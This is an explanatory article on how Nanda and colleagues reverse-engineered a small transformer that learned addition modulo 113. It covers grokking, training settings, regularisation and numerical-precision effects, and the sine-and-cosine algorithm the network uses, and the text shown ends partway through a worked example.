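# How a small transformer's modular addition was reverse-engineered, and how the work went from forum post to ICLR paper

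## Grokking, modular addition and the one-layer transformer

On 15 August 2022, Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum posted *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* to the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety. It analysed a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, that had been trained to add whole numbers modulo 113. Lieberum set up a minimal network and noticed that its internal activity was periodic. Nanda then reverse-engineered the algorithm from the network's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. The network turns each input number into an angle, adds the angles with trigonometric identities, and reads off the answer. The conference paper that followed, *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), added Lawrence Chan, Jess Smith and Jacob Steinhardt as authors and repeated the analysis on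 other networks of the same kind.

Modular addition works like a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14 and a clock starts over at twelve. In general, modular addition divides the sum of a and b by a whole number P and keeps the remainder. With P = 113, 40 + 50 is still 90, but 100 + 50 = 150 becomes 37. In effect, the numbers 0 to 112 lie on a circle, where 0 follows 112 and adding b means moving b places forward. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of a and b, so the whole task fits in one square table.

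### Generalising long after memorising

The idea of training a network on such tables comes from *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), written by a group then at OpenAI. They used many operations on pairs of symbols, including addition, subtraction and division modulo 97, several polynomials, and the composition of permutations of five objects. For each operation, they trained a network on a random part of the table and tested whether it could predict the rest. They used transformers with two layers and about 400,000 weights, excluding the embeddings.

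In these tables, each number is an arbitrary symbol with no digits or order, so the network must learn any structure the numbers have from the equations. Addition modulo 96 and multiplication modulo 97 (leaving out zero) are therefore the same task for the network, because renaming the symbols turns one table into the other. Subtraction and division are related in the same way, and Power and colleagues found that the two needed about the same amount of data.

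Power and colleagues' best-known run is division modulo 97, with half the table as training data. Accuracy on the training half was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-back half barely improved until about step 100,000 and reached the same level only near step 1,000,000. The loss on the held-back half (a measure of how little probability the network gives to the right answers) rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then fell. They named this delayed generalisation "grokking".

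They chose this run to emphasise the delay. In most of their experiments they used weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, and stopped after 100,000 steps. In this one they turned weight decay off and trained ten times as long. The delay also depends heavily on the amount of data. When the network trains on a large share of the table, the two accuracy curves rise more or less together, and they separate only near the smallest share from which the network can generalise. On the permutation task, when the network trained on about 25 to 30% of the table, removing a further 1% of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. Weight decay more than halved the data needed, compared with most of the other interventions they tried. The network never generalised on some tables, including x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even when it trained on 95% of the entries.

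Grokking ran against practice as well as theory. Someone who sees perfect training accuracy and a worsening loss on held-out data normally concludes that the network has overfitted and stops the run. People knew that the held-out loss sometimes improves again later, but they regarded such cases as unusual and the gains in accuracy as small. Here held-out accuracy rose from chance to perfect after the network was already right about every training example, which makes it hard to see what was still causing the network to change. Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026), in *A Survey on Grokking*, still treat this as the central question of the subject.

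One early clue came from Power and colleagues, who projected the output weights of a modular-addition network onto a plane and found that the numbers formed a ring, with each step around it adding 8. They did not explain how the network might use the ring.

### The explanations on offer in mid-2022

*Grokking Grokking* (Millidge, 2022), a blog post that its author labelled as mostly speculative, suggested that a network comes to generalise by wandering at random. A network with far more weights than training examples has a connected surface of weight settings that fit the data perfectly. On this account, training reaches the surface at a fairly random point, most likely one that memorises. Random noise in the training steps then moves the network along the surface until it reaches a region that generalises. Weight decay shortens the search if such regions lie where the weights are small.

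Millidge's account has held up poorly for Nanda and colleagues' network. It relies on noise from computing each training step on a random sample of the data, but they computed every step on the full training set, and their networks still grokked. Bertolotti and Cazzola also report experiments by Boaz Barak and colleagues on a different task, sparse parity, which found no lucky starting points, no speed-up from running several copies at once, and a hidden quantity that improved throughout the apparent standstill. The idea still has defenders. Millidge returned to it in the blog post *Addendum to Grokking Grokking* (2023), and Kozyrev's *How to explain grokking* (2024) recast it in terms of Brownian motion and thermodynamics.

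Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, looked instead at how the network arranges its symbols. Their toy model assigns each number a point in space, adds the points for a and b, and passes only the total to a decoder, which produces the answer. If training arranges the points so that 6 and 8 have the same total as 5 and 9, a decoder that has learned 6 + 8 also gets 5 + 9 right without having seen it. With enough training pairs, such matches force all the points into a regular pattern. For ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9, their theory predicted that this takes about 40% of the addition table, and their experiments confirmed this. The theory also correctly predicted that, above this threshold, networks trained on more data generalize sooner.

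Liu and colleagues then varied the learning rates and the weight decay and sorted the outcomes into four phases: comprehension, where the network generalises promptly; grokking; memorisation; and confusion, where it fails even on the training data. On this view, grokking is a badly tuned version of comprehension, and better settings can remove the delay. The theory treats the decoder as a black box. Bertolotti and Cazzola also cite later work on networks that had a good arrangement and still did not generalise, so a good arrangement is not sufficient. Two months after the forum post, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attributed grokking mainly to the overall size of the weights, and used this to produce it on images, language and molecules.

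The last proposal concerned the optimiser, the rule that turns the slope of the loss into a change in the weights. Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, trained transformers on modular division without weight decay, using Adam, a common optimiser that sets a separate step size for each weight. Once every training answer is right, the loss can still fall a little if the network becomes more confident, so the weights of the last layer keep growing. The growth ends in a jolt, when the training loss spikes, the earlier layers change quickly, and the last layer stops growing for a while. Then the cycle begins again. Accuracy on held-back data tended to rise sharply near these jolts. When they raised ε, a small constant in Adam's formula that damps its steps when the slopes are tiny, the jolts disappeared, and at the largest value the network had not generalised after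 500,000 steps. Jolts and generalisation clearly occur together in these runs, but ε alters every late step of training, so the experiment does not quite show that the jolts cause the generalisation.

Weight decay is another reason for caution about applying the slingshot to the network that adds modulo 113. Bertolotti and Cazzola note that slingshots vanish when weight decay is on. Thilak and colleagues worked without it, as did Power and colleagues in their million-step run, but Nanda and colleagues found that their networks grokked only with weight decay or some other form of regularisation (anything that discourages needlessly complicated solutions). So slingshots may well explain the famous curve but have little to do with the modulo-113 network.

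Bertolotti and Cazzola now count eleven candidate mechanisms for grokking and do not favor one, since several could operate at different stages of the same run. In 2022, nobody had yet described what computation a network performs once it has grokked, which requires examining the network's parts.

### The parts of the network

The network that Nanda and colleagues analyse most fully, their "mainline model", has a single transformer layer. Its input is three tokens, the units a transformer processes: the number a, the number b and an equals sign. It must output the answer at the equals sign.

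Each number enters as a one-hot vector, a list of 113 entries with a 1 in the place for that number and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix $W_E$ selects one column, a list of 128 numbers. The embedding is therefore a lookup table that can hold any function of the input number, including a sine wave. The network then adds a vector for the token's position in the sequence. The resulting 128 numbers at each position form the residual stream, a running total to which later parts of the network add their output.

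Attention is the only part that moves information from one position to another. The mainline model has four attention heads, which work in parallel, and each has four matrices of its own. Two of them, for queries and keys, settle where the information comes from. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position i and $x_=$ for the one at the equals sign; then the head gives position i the score

$$s_i = (W_K x_i)\cdot(W_Q x_=)$$

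and the softmax function converts the three scores into positive weights $A_i$ that add up to 1. The value and output matrices determine what the head carries over, and the head adds the following to the residual stream at the equals sign:

$$\sum_i A_i\, W_O W_V x_i$$

In the trained model, only 0.1 to 0.4% of the attention weight from the equals sign falls on itself, so each head divides almost all its attention between a and b. The weights $A_i$ depend on a and b and multiply vectors that also depend on a or b. Attention can therefore multiply a quantity computed from a by one computed from b, which no single matrix multiplication can do.

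The MLP (multilayer perceptron) comes after attention and has 512 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the 128 numbers at the equals sign, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero if it is negative. This cut-off is called ReLU, and along with attention it lets the network do more than add and rescale. The matrix $W_{out}$ sends the neurons' output back into the residual stream, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the stream into 113 logits, one raw score for each possible answer c.

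Some of the residual stream bypasses the neurons. When Nanda and colleagues deleted this bypass, accuracy did not change, and the loss rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.12 × 10⁻⁷, a large increase in relative terms but on a tiny base. Deleting the attention heads, by contrast, sent the loss to 24.3. They therefore ignored the bypass and merged the last two matrices into one, the neuron-logit map $W_L = W_U W_{out}$, so that

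$$\text{Logits}(a,b) \approx W_L\,\text{MLP}(a,b)$$

where MLP(a, b) is the list of the 512 neurons' activations.

Training needs one number that expresses how wrong the logits are. Another softmax converts the logits $z_c$ into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct answer c*, averaged over the examples:

$$-\log\frac{e^{z_{c^*}}}{\sum_c e^{z_c}}$$

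At chance, a network gives all 113 answers equal probability and has a loss of ln 113, about 4.73. A loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to a probability of about 0.9999998 on the right answer.

### What it means to reverse-engineer a network

By the dimensions above, the mainline model has a little over 225,000 weights, which on their own don't show how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover the algorithm from the weights by working out what quantity each part computes and how the next part uses it, in enough detail that a person could write the procedure down and predict the network's output from it. Nanda and colleagues took the approach from earlier work on circuits, the parts of a network that each carry out one identifiable computation.

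A network that has memorized the training pairs and one that has learned modular addition give the same answers on those pairs. Testing on held-out pairs can tell the two apart, but testing outputs alone cannot show how the second network adds, because more than one method would give the correct answers.

The modulo-113 task suits this kind of analysis because it is small enough to inspect in full. A researcher can run all 12,769 inputs, record what every neuron does on each, and plot one neuron's behaviour as a 113 by 113 grid. A claim such as "this neuron is a wave in a and b" can then be checked at every point. In a language model, which has far too many possible inputs to list, the same claim could only be checked on a sample. The right answers follow from short, well-understood mathematics, which gives some idea of what to look for. Lieberum's set-up also left out layer normalisation,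 a rescaling step in most transformers that makes it harder to follow a quantity from one matrix to the next. Even so, Nanda and colleagues report that the analysis took a significant amount of manual effort.

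## Training a network that groks

Nanda and colleagues trained the one-layer network described above, with 32 dimensions in each attention head. They chose 30% of the 12,769 pairs at random, which gave 3,830 training examples, and kept the other 8,939 for testing. They trained for 40,000 steps using the optimiser AdamW, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Each step used all 3,830 training examples, so a step here is also an epoch, one pass through the training data.

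Training accuracy soon reached 100%. Test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000, then climbed to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues saw the same pattern from all five random starting points they tried. In 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, an independent replication, training accuracy passed 99% at epoch 136 and test accuracy passed 90% at epoch 10,017. That run took 21 minutes on a single L4 GPU and would take about three hours on an ordinary CPU.

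### Why these settings

Some of the settings make the network easier to analyse and have little to do with grokking. The number 113 is prime, so a wave that fits a whole number of cycles into the numbers 0 to 112 does not repeat within that range. On a clock with twelve hours, a wave with four cycles repeats every three hours, so it has the same value at one o'clock and four o'clock. Many transformers "tie" their embeddings, using one matrix both to read tokens in and to score the answers. Nanda and colleagues kept two separate matrices, which lets researchers study how the network represents its inputs separately from how it forms its outputs.

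Training on the full batch removes the noise from sampling the data, but it does not make a run repeatable. 575-lab trained twice with the same settings, seed and data split and got two different networks. One used four frequencies and reached 100% test accuracy, and the other used five and reached 99.84%. 575-lab attributes this to the graphics processor, which can add numbers in a different order each time. This causes tiny rounding differences that grow over 40,000 steps. A study of how a network developed therefore needs copies saved during training, because rerunning with the same seed may not reproduce the network. 575-lab saved a copy every 100 epochs.

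The run is longer than it needs to be. In 575-lab's run, the embeddings stopped changing after about epoch 15,000. Nanda trained his original network for 50,000 epochs but analysed it as it stood before epoch 43,000, when it changed slightly again, for reasons he could not explain, and began attending to the equals sign.

The optimiser matters more. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's slope and a running average $v$ of the squared slope, and divides one by the square root of the other, so that weights with small slopes move about as fast as weights with large ones. AdamW adds weight decay as a separate term:

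$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda\theta$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay coefficient. With $\eta$ = 0.001 and $\lambda$ = 1, weight decay shrinks each weight by 0.1% per epoch. Without other updates, a weight would lose about 63% of its size in 1,000 epochs.

An older method adds a penalty on squared weights to the loss. The two methods are equivalent under plain gradient descent, but Adam rescales the penalty's slope along with the rest, which penalises weights with small slopes more heavily, as Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) note in *Grokking Can Be Steered*. Weight-decay values from the two methods therefore aren't directly comparable. Sager and colleagues use the older method with a value of 0.001, a thousandth of Nanda and colleagues' value.

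The learning rate and weight decay are also specific to Adam. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026), AdamW with these two values grokked on a task modulo 97 from all three starting points, while plain gradient descent got only 1.9% of its training examples right after 20,000 steps. The paper tested only one configuration of gradient descent, without momentum or a longer run, so the result mostly shows that the recipe doesn't work unchanged with another optimiser.

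### How much data, and which prime

Nanda and colleagues varied the prime and the share of the addition table used for training. The table below compares their results with 575-lab's second run, which used a smaller prime and a larger share of the data. The counts of training pairs are calculated from the percentages.

| P | Share of the table | Training pairs | Weight decay | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
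| 53 | 30% | 843 | 1 | never generalises | Nanda and colleagues |
| 53 | 30% | 843 | 5 | groks | Nanda and colleagues |
| 53 | 50% | 1,404 | 1 | groks | 575-lab |
| 113 | 10–20% | 1,277–2,554 | 1 | no generalisation in 40,000 epochs | Nanda and colleagues |
| 113 | 30–50% | 3,830–6,384 | 1 | groks | Nanda and colleagues |
| 113 | 60% or more | 7,661 or more | 1 | generalises at once | Nanda and colleagues |
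| 401 | 5–10% | 8,040–16,080 | 1 | memorises, never generalises | Nanda and colleagues |
| 401 | 20% | 32,160 | 1 | generalises at once | Nanda and colleagues |
| 401 | 30% | 48,240 | 0.3–8 | generalises at once | Nanda and colleagues |

Grokking happens when the training set is neither too small nor too large. Within that range, networks trained on less data take longer to generalise, although they memorise at about the same speed. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to memorisation needing larger weights as the number of pairs grows, while a general rule needs weights of the same size for any number of pairs. They suggest that P = 53 needed more weight decay because 843 pairs can be memorised with small weights. 575-lab's run fits this explanation. With 1,404 pairs, the same prime grokked at the usual weight decay, and test accuracy passed 90% at epoch 1,637.

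The networks at P = 401 did learn to add, but without a delay. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of examples, but that cannot be the whole explanation. Networks trained on 10% of the pairs never generalised, even though those 16,080 pairs are more than the entire table for P = 113. No run used a share between 10% and 20%, so networks at P = 401 may well grok somewhere in that range.

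The range of training shares that produces grokking also depends on the set-up. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trains on 20% of the pairs modulo 97, on the grounds that networks trained on larger shares generalise without the delay. At P = 113, Nanda and colleagues saw grokking at 30 to 50% but not at 20%. Anyone who changes the prime, the architecture or the optimiser will probably have to search for the right share again.

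### Weight decay and its substitutes

Nanda and colleagues also trained networks with weight decays of 0.3 and 3. They write in the appendix that larger weight decay speeds up grokking, but the averages they give there are about 3,000 epochs at 0.3, 5,000 to 10,000 at 1 and 20,000 at 3, which is the opposite. In the main text and the caption of the relevant figure, they write that smaller weight decay slows grokking down, so they most likely swapped the counts for 0.3 and 3.

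Later theory supports this reading. Truong and colleagues, in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), treat the delay as the time that weight decay needs to shrink a memorising network, which has large weights, to a general one with smaller weights. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, gives their law as

$$T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{mem}} = \Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{\gamma_{\text{eff}}}\,\log\frac{\lVert\theta_{\text{mem}}\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta_{\text{post}}\rVert^2}\right)$$

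The left side is the number of steps between memorising and generalising. The logarithm compares the squared size of the weights at those two points, $\gamma_{\text{eff}}$ is the rate at which weight decay shrinks them, and $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". If that rate is proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay, a network that takes 5,000 to 10,000 epochs at a weight decay of 1 should take roughly 17,000 to 33,000 at 0.3 and 1,700 to 3,300 at 3. The printed figures fall inside those ranges if they are swapped, so that 20,000 goes with 0.3 and 3,000 with 3. The learning rate had a similar effect in Yildirim's ordinary transformers, where a sixfold increase, from 0.0001 to 0.0006, cut the mean time to grok about sevenfold, from 54,160 epochs to 7,800.

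In the run without weight decay, which never generalised, Nanda and colleagues found no sign that the general algorithm had begun to form. They then tried two substitutes for weight decay, with three random starting points each. Dropout switches off each neuron at random with probability p during training and scales up the others to compensate. All three networks grokked with p = 0.2 and with p = 0.5, though those with p = 0.2 ended at about 99.6% accuracy and a test loss between 0.2 and 0.45, around a million times that of the mainline model. The other substitute, an L1 penalty, adds the absolute size of the weights to the loss. It did not produce grokking at any of the strengths they tried (1, 10 and 100).

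Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay and dropout both push the network to spread its computation over many neurons, as the general algorithm requires, while L1 concentrates it in a few. Sager and colleagues' results make this doubtful. They trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 31, using the older kind of weight decay. When the network had just fitted its training data, the computation was spread almost evenly over the first layer's 256 neurons, but it became concentrated during the delay before grokking. By the end, the equivalent of about 154 neurons carried out the computation and about 84 were nearly unused. The networks still grokked and still computed with waves, so concentration by itself evidently doesn't prevent grokking. The L1 test also differs from the weight-decay runs because Nanda and colleagues fed the L1 penalty through Adam instead of applying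 it as a separate term. Their result leaves open whether a gentler or separate L1 penalty would work.

### Rounding errors and slingshots

Anyone who follows the recipe in ordinary single precision (float32) is likely to meet sudden spikes in the loss. A float32 number carries 24 binary digits, so adding anything smaller than 2⁻²³, about 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, to 1 gives exactly 1. The loss on one training example can be written as

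$$\log(1+x), \qquad x=\sum_{c\neq c^*} e^{z_c - z_{c^*}}$$

where $c^*$ is the right answer. When the network is confident, $x$ is tiny and the loss is almost equal to $x$. Below about 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, the usual log_softmax function rounds the loss to zero. The mainline model's average loss is only about twice that limit.

Nanda attributes the spikes to rounding errors in the loss. When an example's loss rounds to zero, so does its gradient (the slopes the optimiser uses to change the weights), and the example in effect drops out of the training set. The weights then adjust to fit the remaining examples, which can make the network's answer on the dropped one wrong. Adam's running averages carry the bad update forward for many steps, long enough for the loss to jump. Nanda avoided the problem by converting the logits to double precision (float64) before computing the loss. When he removed only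 this conversion from his code, the spikes appeared.

These spikes look like the slingshots that Thilak and colleagues described in training without weight decay. Nanda and colleagues produced slingshots in a one-layer network by computing the loss at lower precision, and their two-layer networks had large ones despite weight decay. Many of the one-layer networks grokked without slingshots, so slingshots are not needed for grokking when weight decay is used. Nanda and colleagues suggest that without weight decay, slingshots may act as a kind of regularisation that favours the general solution.

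### Whether grokking needs regularisation

Power and colleagues' million-step run had no weight decay, so regularisation cannot be necessary in every set-up. It was still unclear why Nanda and colleagues' network needed it. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trace the need largely to the same rounding error, which can stop learning when nothing limits the size of the logits.

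Like the slingshot account, their argument starts from the fact that a network can still lower its loss by scaling up its logits once every training answer is right. In many networks, making the weights larger scales up the logits. If a network has L layers and no constant terms, multiplying all its weights by $c$ multiplies its output by $c^L$. Prieto and colleagues call this direction of change "naïve loss minimisation". They found that after the network had fitted the training data, the updates to the output layers aligned closely with this direction, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction.

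As the logits grow, the correct answer's logit eventually exceeds the others by so much that rounding removes the wrong answers' terms from the softmax sum. In float32, a gap of about 16 over each wrong answer is enough. The loss is then exactly zero, and so is the gradient for the correct answer. Prieto and colleagues call this "Softmax Collapse".

They tested this explanation on networks with two hidden layers of 200 neurons that learned to add modulo 113 without weight decay. With enough data, test accuracy began to rise, then stalled when the collapse set in. The stall came later at higher precision, first in float16, then in float32, then in float64. When they trained on only 40% of the pairs, the collapse came before test accuracy had improved at all, so the network looked as if it could not grok without regularisation. When they set the gradient for the correct answer to zero by hand,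 generalisation stopped in much the same way.

Their first remedy, StableMax, replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows far more slowly:

$$s(x)=\begin{cases}x+1 & \text{if } x\ge 0\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{1-x} & \text{if } x<0\end{cases}$$

With StableMax as the only change, the network grokked when trained on 40% of the pairs without regularisation, while its weights grew substantially. Grokking therefore doesn't require shrinking weights, and the delay law that Truong and colleagues derive for training with regularisation does not cover these runs. StableMax does not isolate the effect of rounding, however, because it also changes how much larger logits lower the loss, and switching the softmax to float64 did not produce grokking at 40%.

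The second remedy removes naïve loss minimisation itself. Prieto and colleagues' optimiser, ⊥Grad, discards the part of the gradient that points along the weights and keeps the rest:

$$\nabla_\perp L = \nabla L - \frac{\theta\cdot\nabla L}{\theta\cdot\theta}\,\theta$$

A one-layer transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no initial period of overfitting. Whether this is grokking without regularisation depends on what counts as regularisation. ⊥Grad has no weight-decay term, but a small step at right angles to the weights hardly changes their size, so it prevents the same growth that weight decay reverses. Prieto and colleagues likewise explain weight decay as pulling the weights back along the direction in which they would otherwise grow.

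Grokking can also occur without regularisation when the loss does not reward large logits. Prieto and colleagues cite observations of this by Gromov, Kumar and colleagues, and Lyu and colleagues in shallow networks trained with mean squared error. This loss measures how far each output is from a fixed target, so overshooting the target increases the loss. Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise under the same settings, so changing the loss is not a general substitute for weight decay.

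Nanda and colleagues' claim holds for their training setup, which used cross-entropy loss, a small share of the data and an ordinary softmax, but not for modular addition in general. Prieto and colleagues also replaced the one-hot inputs with a random string of 14 binary digits for each number, which makes the training pairs harder to memorise. Training and test accuracy then rose together without regularisation, so the delay between them also depends on how the numbers are encoded.

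### Shortening the delay

Several general methods shorten the delay. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) lists filters that speed up grokking by orders of magnitude by amplifying the slowly changing part of the gradient, and a penalty that speeds it up by as much as 6.3 times by keeping the network's activations near a sphere. None of these methods uses information about the task. If the delay is the time the right internal structure takes to form, supplying that structure at the start should remove the delay, and supplying an equally strong but wrong structure should not.

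Yildirim's experiments on modular addition come close to such a test. He used P = 113, 30% of the pairs and a network as wide as Nanda and colleagues'. He rescaled the residual stream to length 1 before and after each layer component, so that the network could store information only in the stream's direction, and he capped the size of the logits. A network can compute modular addition with angles alone, so this restriction suits the task. At the higher learning rate, ordinary transformers with LayerNorm took a mean of 7,800 epochs to grok. The restricted ones took 820 without weight decay and 1,560 with it, and their training and test accuracy rose together. The restricted networks still computed with waves. When Yildirim kept only the five strongest frequencies in their logits, they retained more than 99% of their accuracy.

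He also removed the delay by forcing every attention head to give each of the three tokens a weight of one third. The heads could then no longer multiply a quantity from a by one from b, so the neurons had to do that multiplication. All ten LayerNorm networks still reached 100% test accuracy, without the long plateau.

The restriction to a sphere failed on Power and colleagues' permutation task, where the order of the two inputs matters and circles are a poor fit. All ten restricted networks memorised the training data but stayed near chance on the test data for 100,000 epochs, while eight of ten ordinary networks grokked. So the restriction does not improve training on every task. Yildirim compared the restricted networks only with networks that use LayerNorm or a close relative, not with Nanda and colleagues' network, which uses neither. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026)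 follows up with 960 further runs, which test how the parts of Yildirim's design interact.

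## How to add with sines and cosines

On AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Nanda recalled staring at the weights for a week and a half before he saw what the network was doing, then spending another week or two refining his account. The algorithm is much easier to follow from input to output than to work out from the weights, and a person could carry out its steps with a calculator. Nanda and colleagues call it Fourier multiplication. Later papers call it the Clock, to distinguish it from the Pizza, an algorithm that some networks learn instead.

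### Waves that wrap around

The recipe uses waves whose frequencies fit the modulus P. For a whole number $k$, let

$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{P}$$

As $x$ runs from 0 to P, the wave $\cos(w_k x)$ goes through exactly $k$ cycles. Adding P to $x$ adds $w_k P = 2\pi k$ to the angle, which is $k$ full turns and changes nothing:

$$\cos(w_k(x+P)) = \cos(w_k x), \qquad \sin(w_k(x+P)) = \sin(w_k x)$$

This makes the "mod P" automatic. Someone adding 100 and 50 modulo 113 has to subtract 113 from 150 to get 37. Cosines make this step unnecessary, because $\cos(w_k \cdot 150)$ and $\cos(w_k \cdot 37)$ are equal for every whole number $k$. If $k$ were 14.5, the extra 113 would add 14.5 turns and flip the sign.

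For P = 113, only frequencies 1 to 56 are distinct. For example, at whole numbers $x$, frequency 99 has the same cosine as frequency 14 and the opposite sine, so it is frequency 14 run backwards.

A cosine and a sine of the same frequency place each number $x$ on a circle, at the point $(\cos(w_k x), \sin(w_k x))$. At frequency 1 the numbers lie in their usual order, about 3.19° apart. At frequency 14 each number lies 44.6° further round than the one before, slightly less than an eighth of a turn, so 8 lands 3.19° short of 0. Neighbours at this frequency differ by 8, as they did on the ring that Power and colleagues found in their network's output weights.

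### The Fourier basis

These waves can also serve as building blocks for any function of the numbers 0 to 112. Take the constant function 1 together with the cosine and sine of each frequency from 1 to 56. That makes 113 functions, and each one is a list of 113 values. Any two of the lists are at right angles, meaning that their entries, multiplied pair by pair and added up, give zero. A space of 113 dimensions has room for exactly 113 such directions, so every function $g$ has one and only one expression of the form

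$$g(x) = A_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{56}\big(A_k\cos(w_k x) + B_k\sin(w_k x)\big)$$

This set of functions is called the Fourier basis. The coefficient $A_k$ is 2/113 times the sum of $g(x)\cos(w_k x)$ over all $x$, $B_k$ is the same with sine in place of cosine, and $A_0$ is the average of $g$. Computing the coefficients is called a discrete Fourier transform.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the short proof that the waves are at right angles. It packs the cosine and sine into one complex number, $\chi_k(x) = e^{i w_k x}$, which is an arrow of length 1 pointing at the angle $w_k x$. Multiplying the arrow for frequency $k$ by the mirror image of the arrow for frequency $k'$ gives an arrow at the angle $w_{k-k'}x$. If the two frequencies are the same, all 113 arrows point the same way. If they differ, the arrows spread evenly around the circle and cancel:

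$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{x}\chi_k(x)\,\overline{\chi_{k'}(x)} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } k=k'\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Rewriting a function in the Fourier basis loses no information, but it can change how many numbers are needed to describe the function. Written out as a list, a wave such as $\cos(w_{14}x + 1)$ looks like 113 unrelated values. In the Fourier basis it has only two non-zero coefficients, one for $\cos(w_{14}x)$ and one for $\sin(w_{14}x)$, so it is called sparse in that basis. A function that equals 1 at $x = 37$ and 0 everywhere else has only one non-zero value in the list, but every frequency contributes to it with the same strength, 2/113. Sparse Fourier coefficients are a sign that a function has a regular, wave-like pattern, since an arbitrary list of values would almost certainly involve every frequency.

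A quantity that depends on both inputs, such as one neuron's activation, can be written as a 113 by 113 grid. The basis for these grids is every product of one basis function of $a$ and one basis function of $b$. There are 12,769 such products, as many as the grid has cells. The grid $\cos(w_{14}(a+b))$ is a combination of only two of them.

### From numbers to logits

The algorithm first places each input on a circle by finding the cosine and sine of its angle, which is $w_k a$ for the first number and $w_k b$ for the second. Each input has only 113 possible values, so the embedding can look up these sines and cosines with one matrix multiplication.

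The next task is to find the point for $a + b$. In Zhao's notation this takes one multiplication, because the angles of two arrows add when the arrows are multiplied:

$$\chi_k(a+b) = \chi_k(a)\,\chi_k(b)$$

Write $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ for the angles $w_k a$ and $w_k b$, so that the angle for $a + b$ is their sum. Multiplying out the real and imaginary parts then gives the trigonometric identities that the network uses:

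$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$
$$\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

(Nanda and colleagues' paper misprints the first identity, with $\cos(w_k a)$ twice in the first term.) Geometrically, the network rotates by the angle for $a$ and then by the angle for $b$.

It then has to compare the result with each candidate answer $c$, which it does by turning back through the angle for $c$:

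$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

If $c$ is right, the turns cancel and the cosine is 1. If $c$ is wrong, some angle is left over and the cosine is less than 1. The logit for $c$ adds up these cosines over the frequencies in use, each with its own positive weight $\alpha_k$:

$$\text{Logit}_c = \sum_k \alpha_k\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The comparison with $c$ needs no further multiplication of activations, because $c$ is not an input. The network scores all 113 answers at once, so $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are fixed numbers that can be stored in a weight matrix. As Nanda puts it on AXRP, "a and b are activations, c is a parameter". Adding and subtracting the products is also linear, so a single matrix can map the four products at each frequency to the 113 logits. With five frequencies, that matrix needs 20 of the 12,769 products in the two-dimensional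 basis.

### Why adding is not enough

The products require more than looking up values for $a$ and for $b$ and adding them. A network limited to those operations could only compute functions of the form $f(a) + g(b)$. Any two values of $a$ and any two of $b$ mark out the four corners of a rectangle in the grid, and for a function of this form, the two pairs of opposite corners must have the same sum. The wave $\cos(w_{14}(a+b))$ violates this condition. With $a$ and $b$ each equal to 0 or 4, the corners (0, 0) and (4, 4) add up to 1.998, while (0, 4) and (4, 0) add up to −1.999.

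No other choice of $f$ and $g$ for each logit would let a network that only adds get the whole table right. Hold $a$ fixed and let $b$ run through all 113 values. The right answer then takes every value of $c$ exactly once, so the part of its logit that comes from $a$ has the same average as that part across all the logits. The same holds for the part that comes from $b$ when $b$ is fixed and $a$ varies. Averaged over the whole table, the right answer's logit therefore equals the average of all the logits. If the right answer had the highest logit for every pair, its average would have to be higher than that.

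Some nonlinearity is necessary, but it doesn't have to be a product. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) constructs a network whose neurons output the sine of their input. The first layer stores the angle $w_k x$ for each number and adds the angles of the inputs, which is a linear operation. The sine then turns the total into $\sin(w_k(a+b))$. A second neuron at the same frequency adds a quarter turn to the angle, which produces the cosine. The construction needs two neurons per frequency and works for sums of any fixed number of terms. The mainline model uses ReLU neurons, which are not periodic, so its attention heads and neurons have to compute the products together.

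### A worked sum

For 100 + 50 at frequency 14, each unit adds 44.6°, so 100 lies at about 4,460°, which is twelve full turns plus 140.2°. The table gives the points for the two inputs and two candidate answers.

| Number | Angle at frequency 14 | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 140.2° | −0.768 | 0.640 |
| 50 | 70.1° | 0.341 | 0.940 |
| 37 | 210.3° | −0.864 | −0.504 |
| 45 | 207.1° | −0.890 | −0.455 |

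The identities for the sum give

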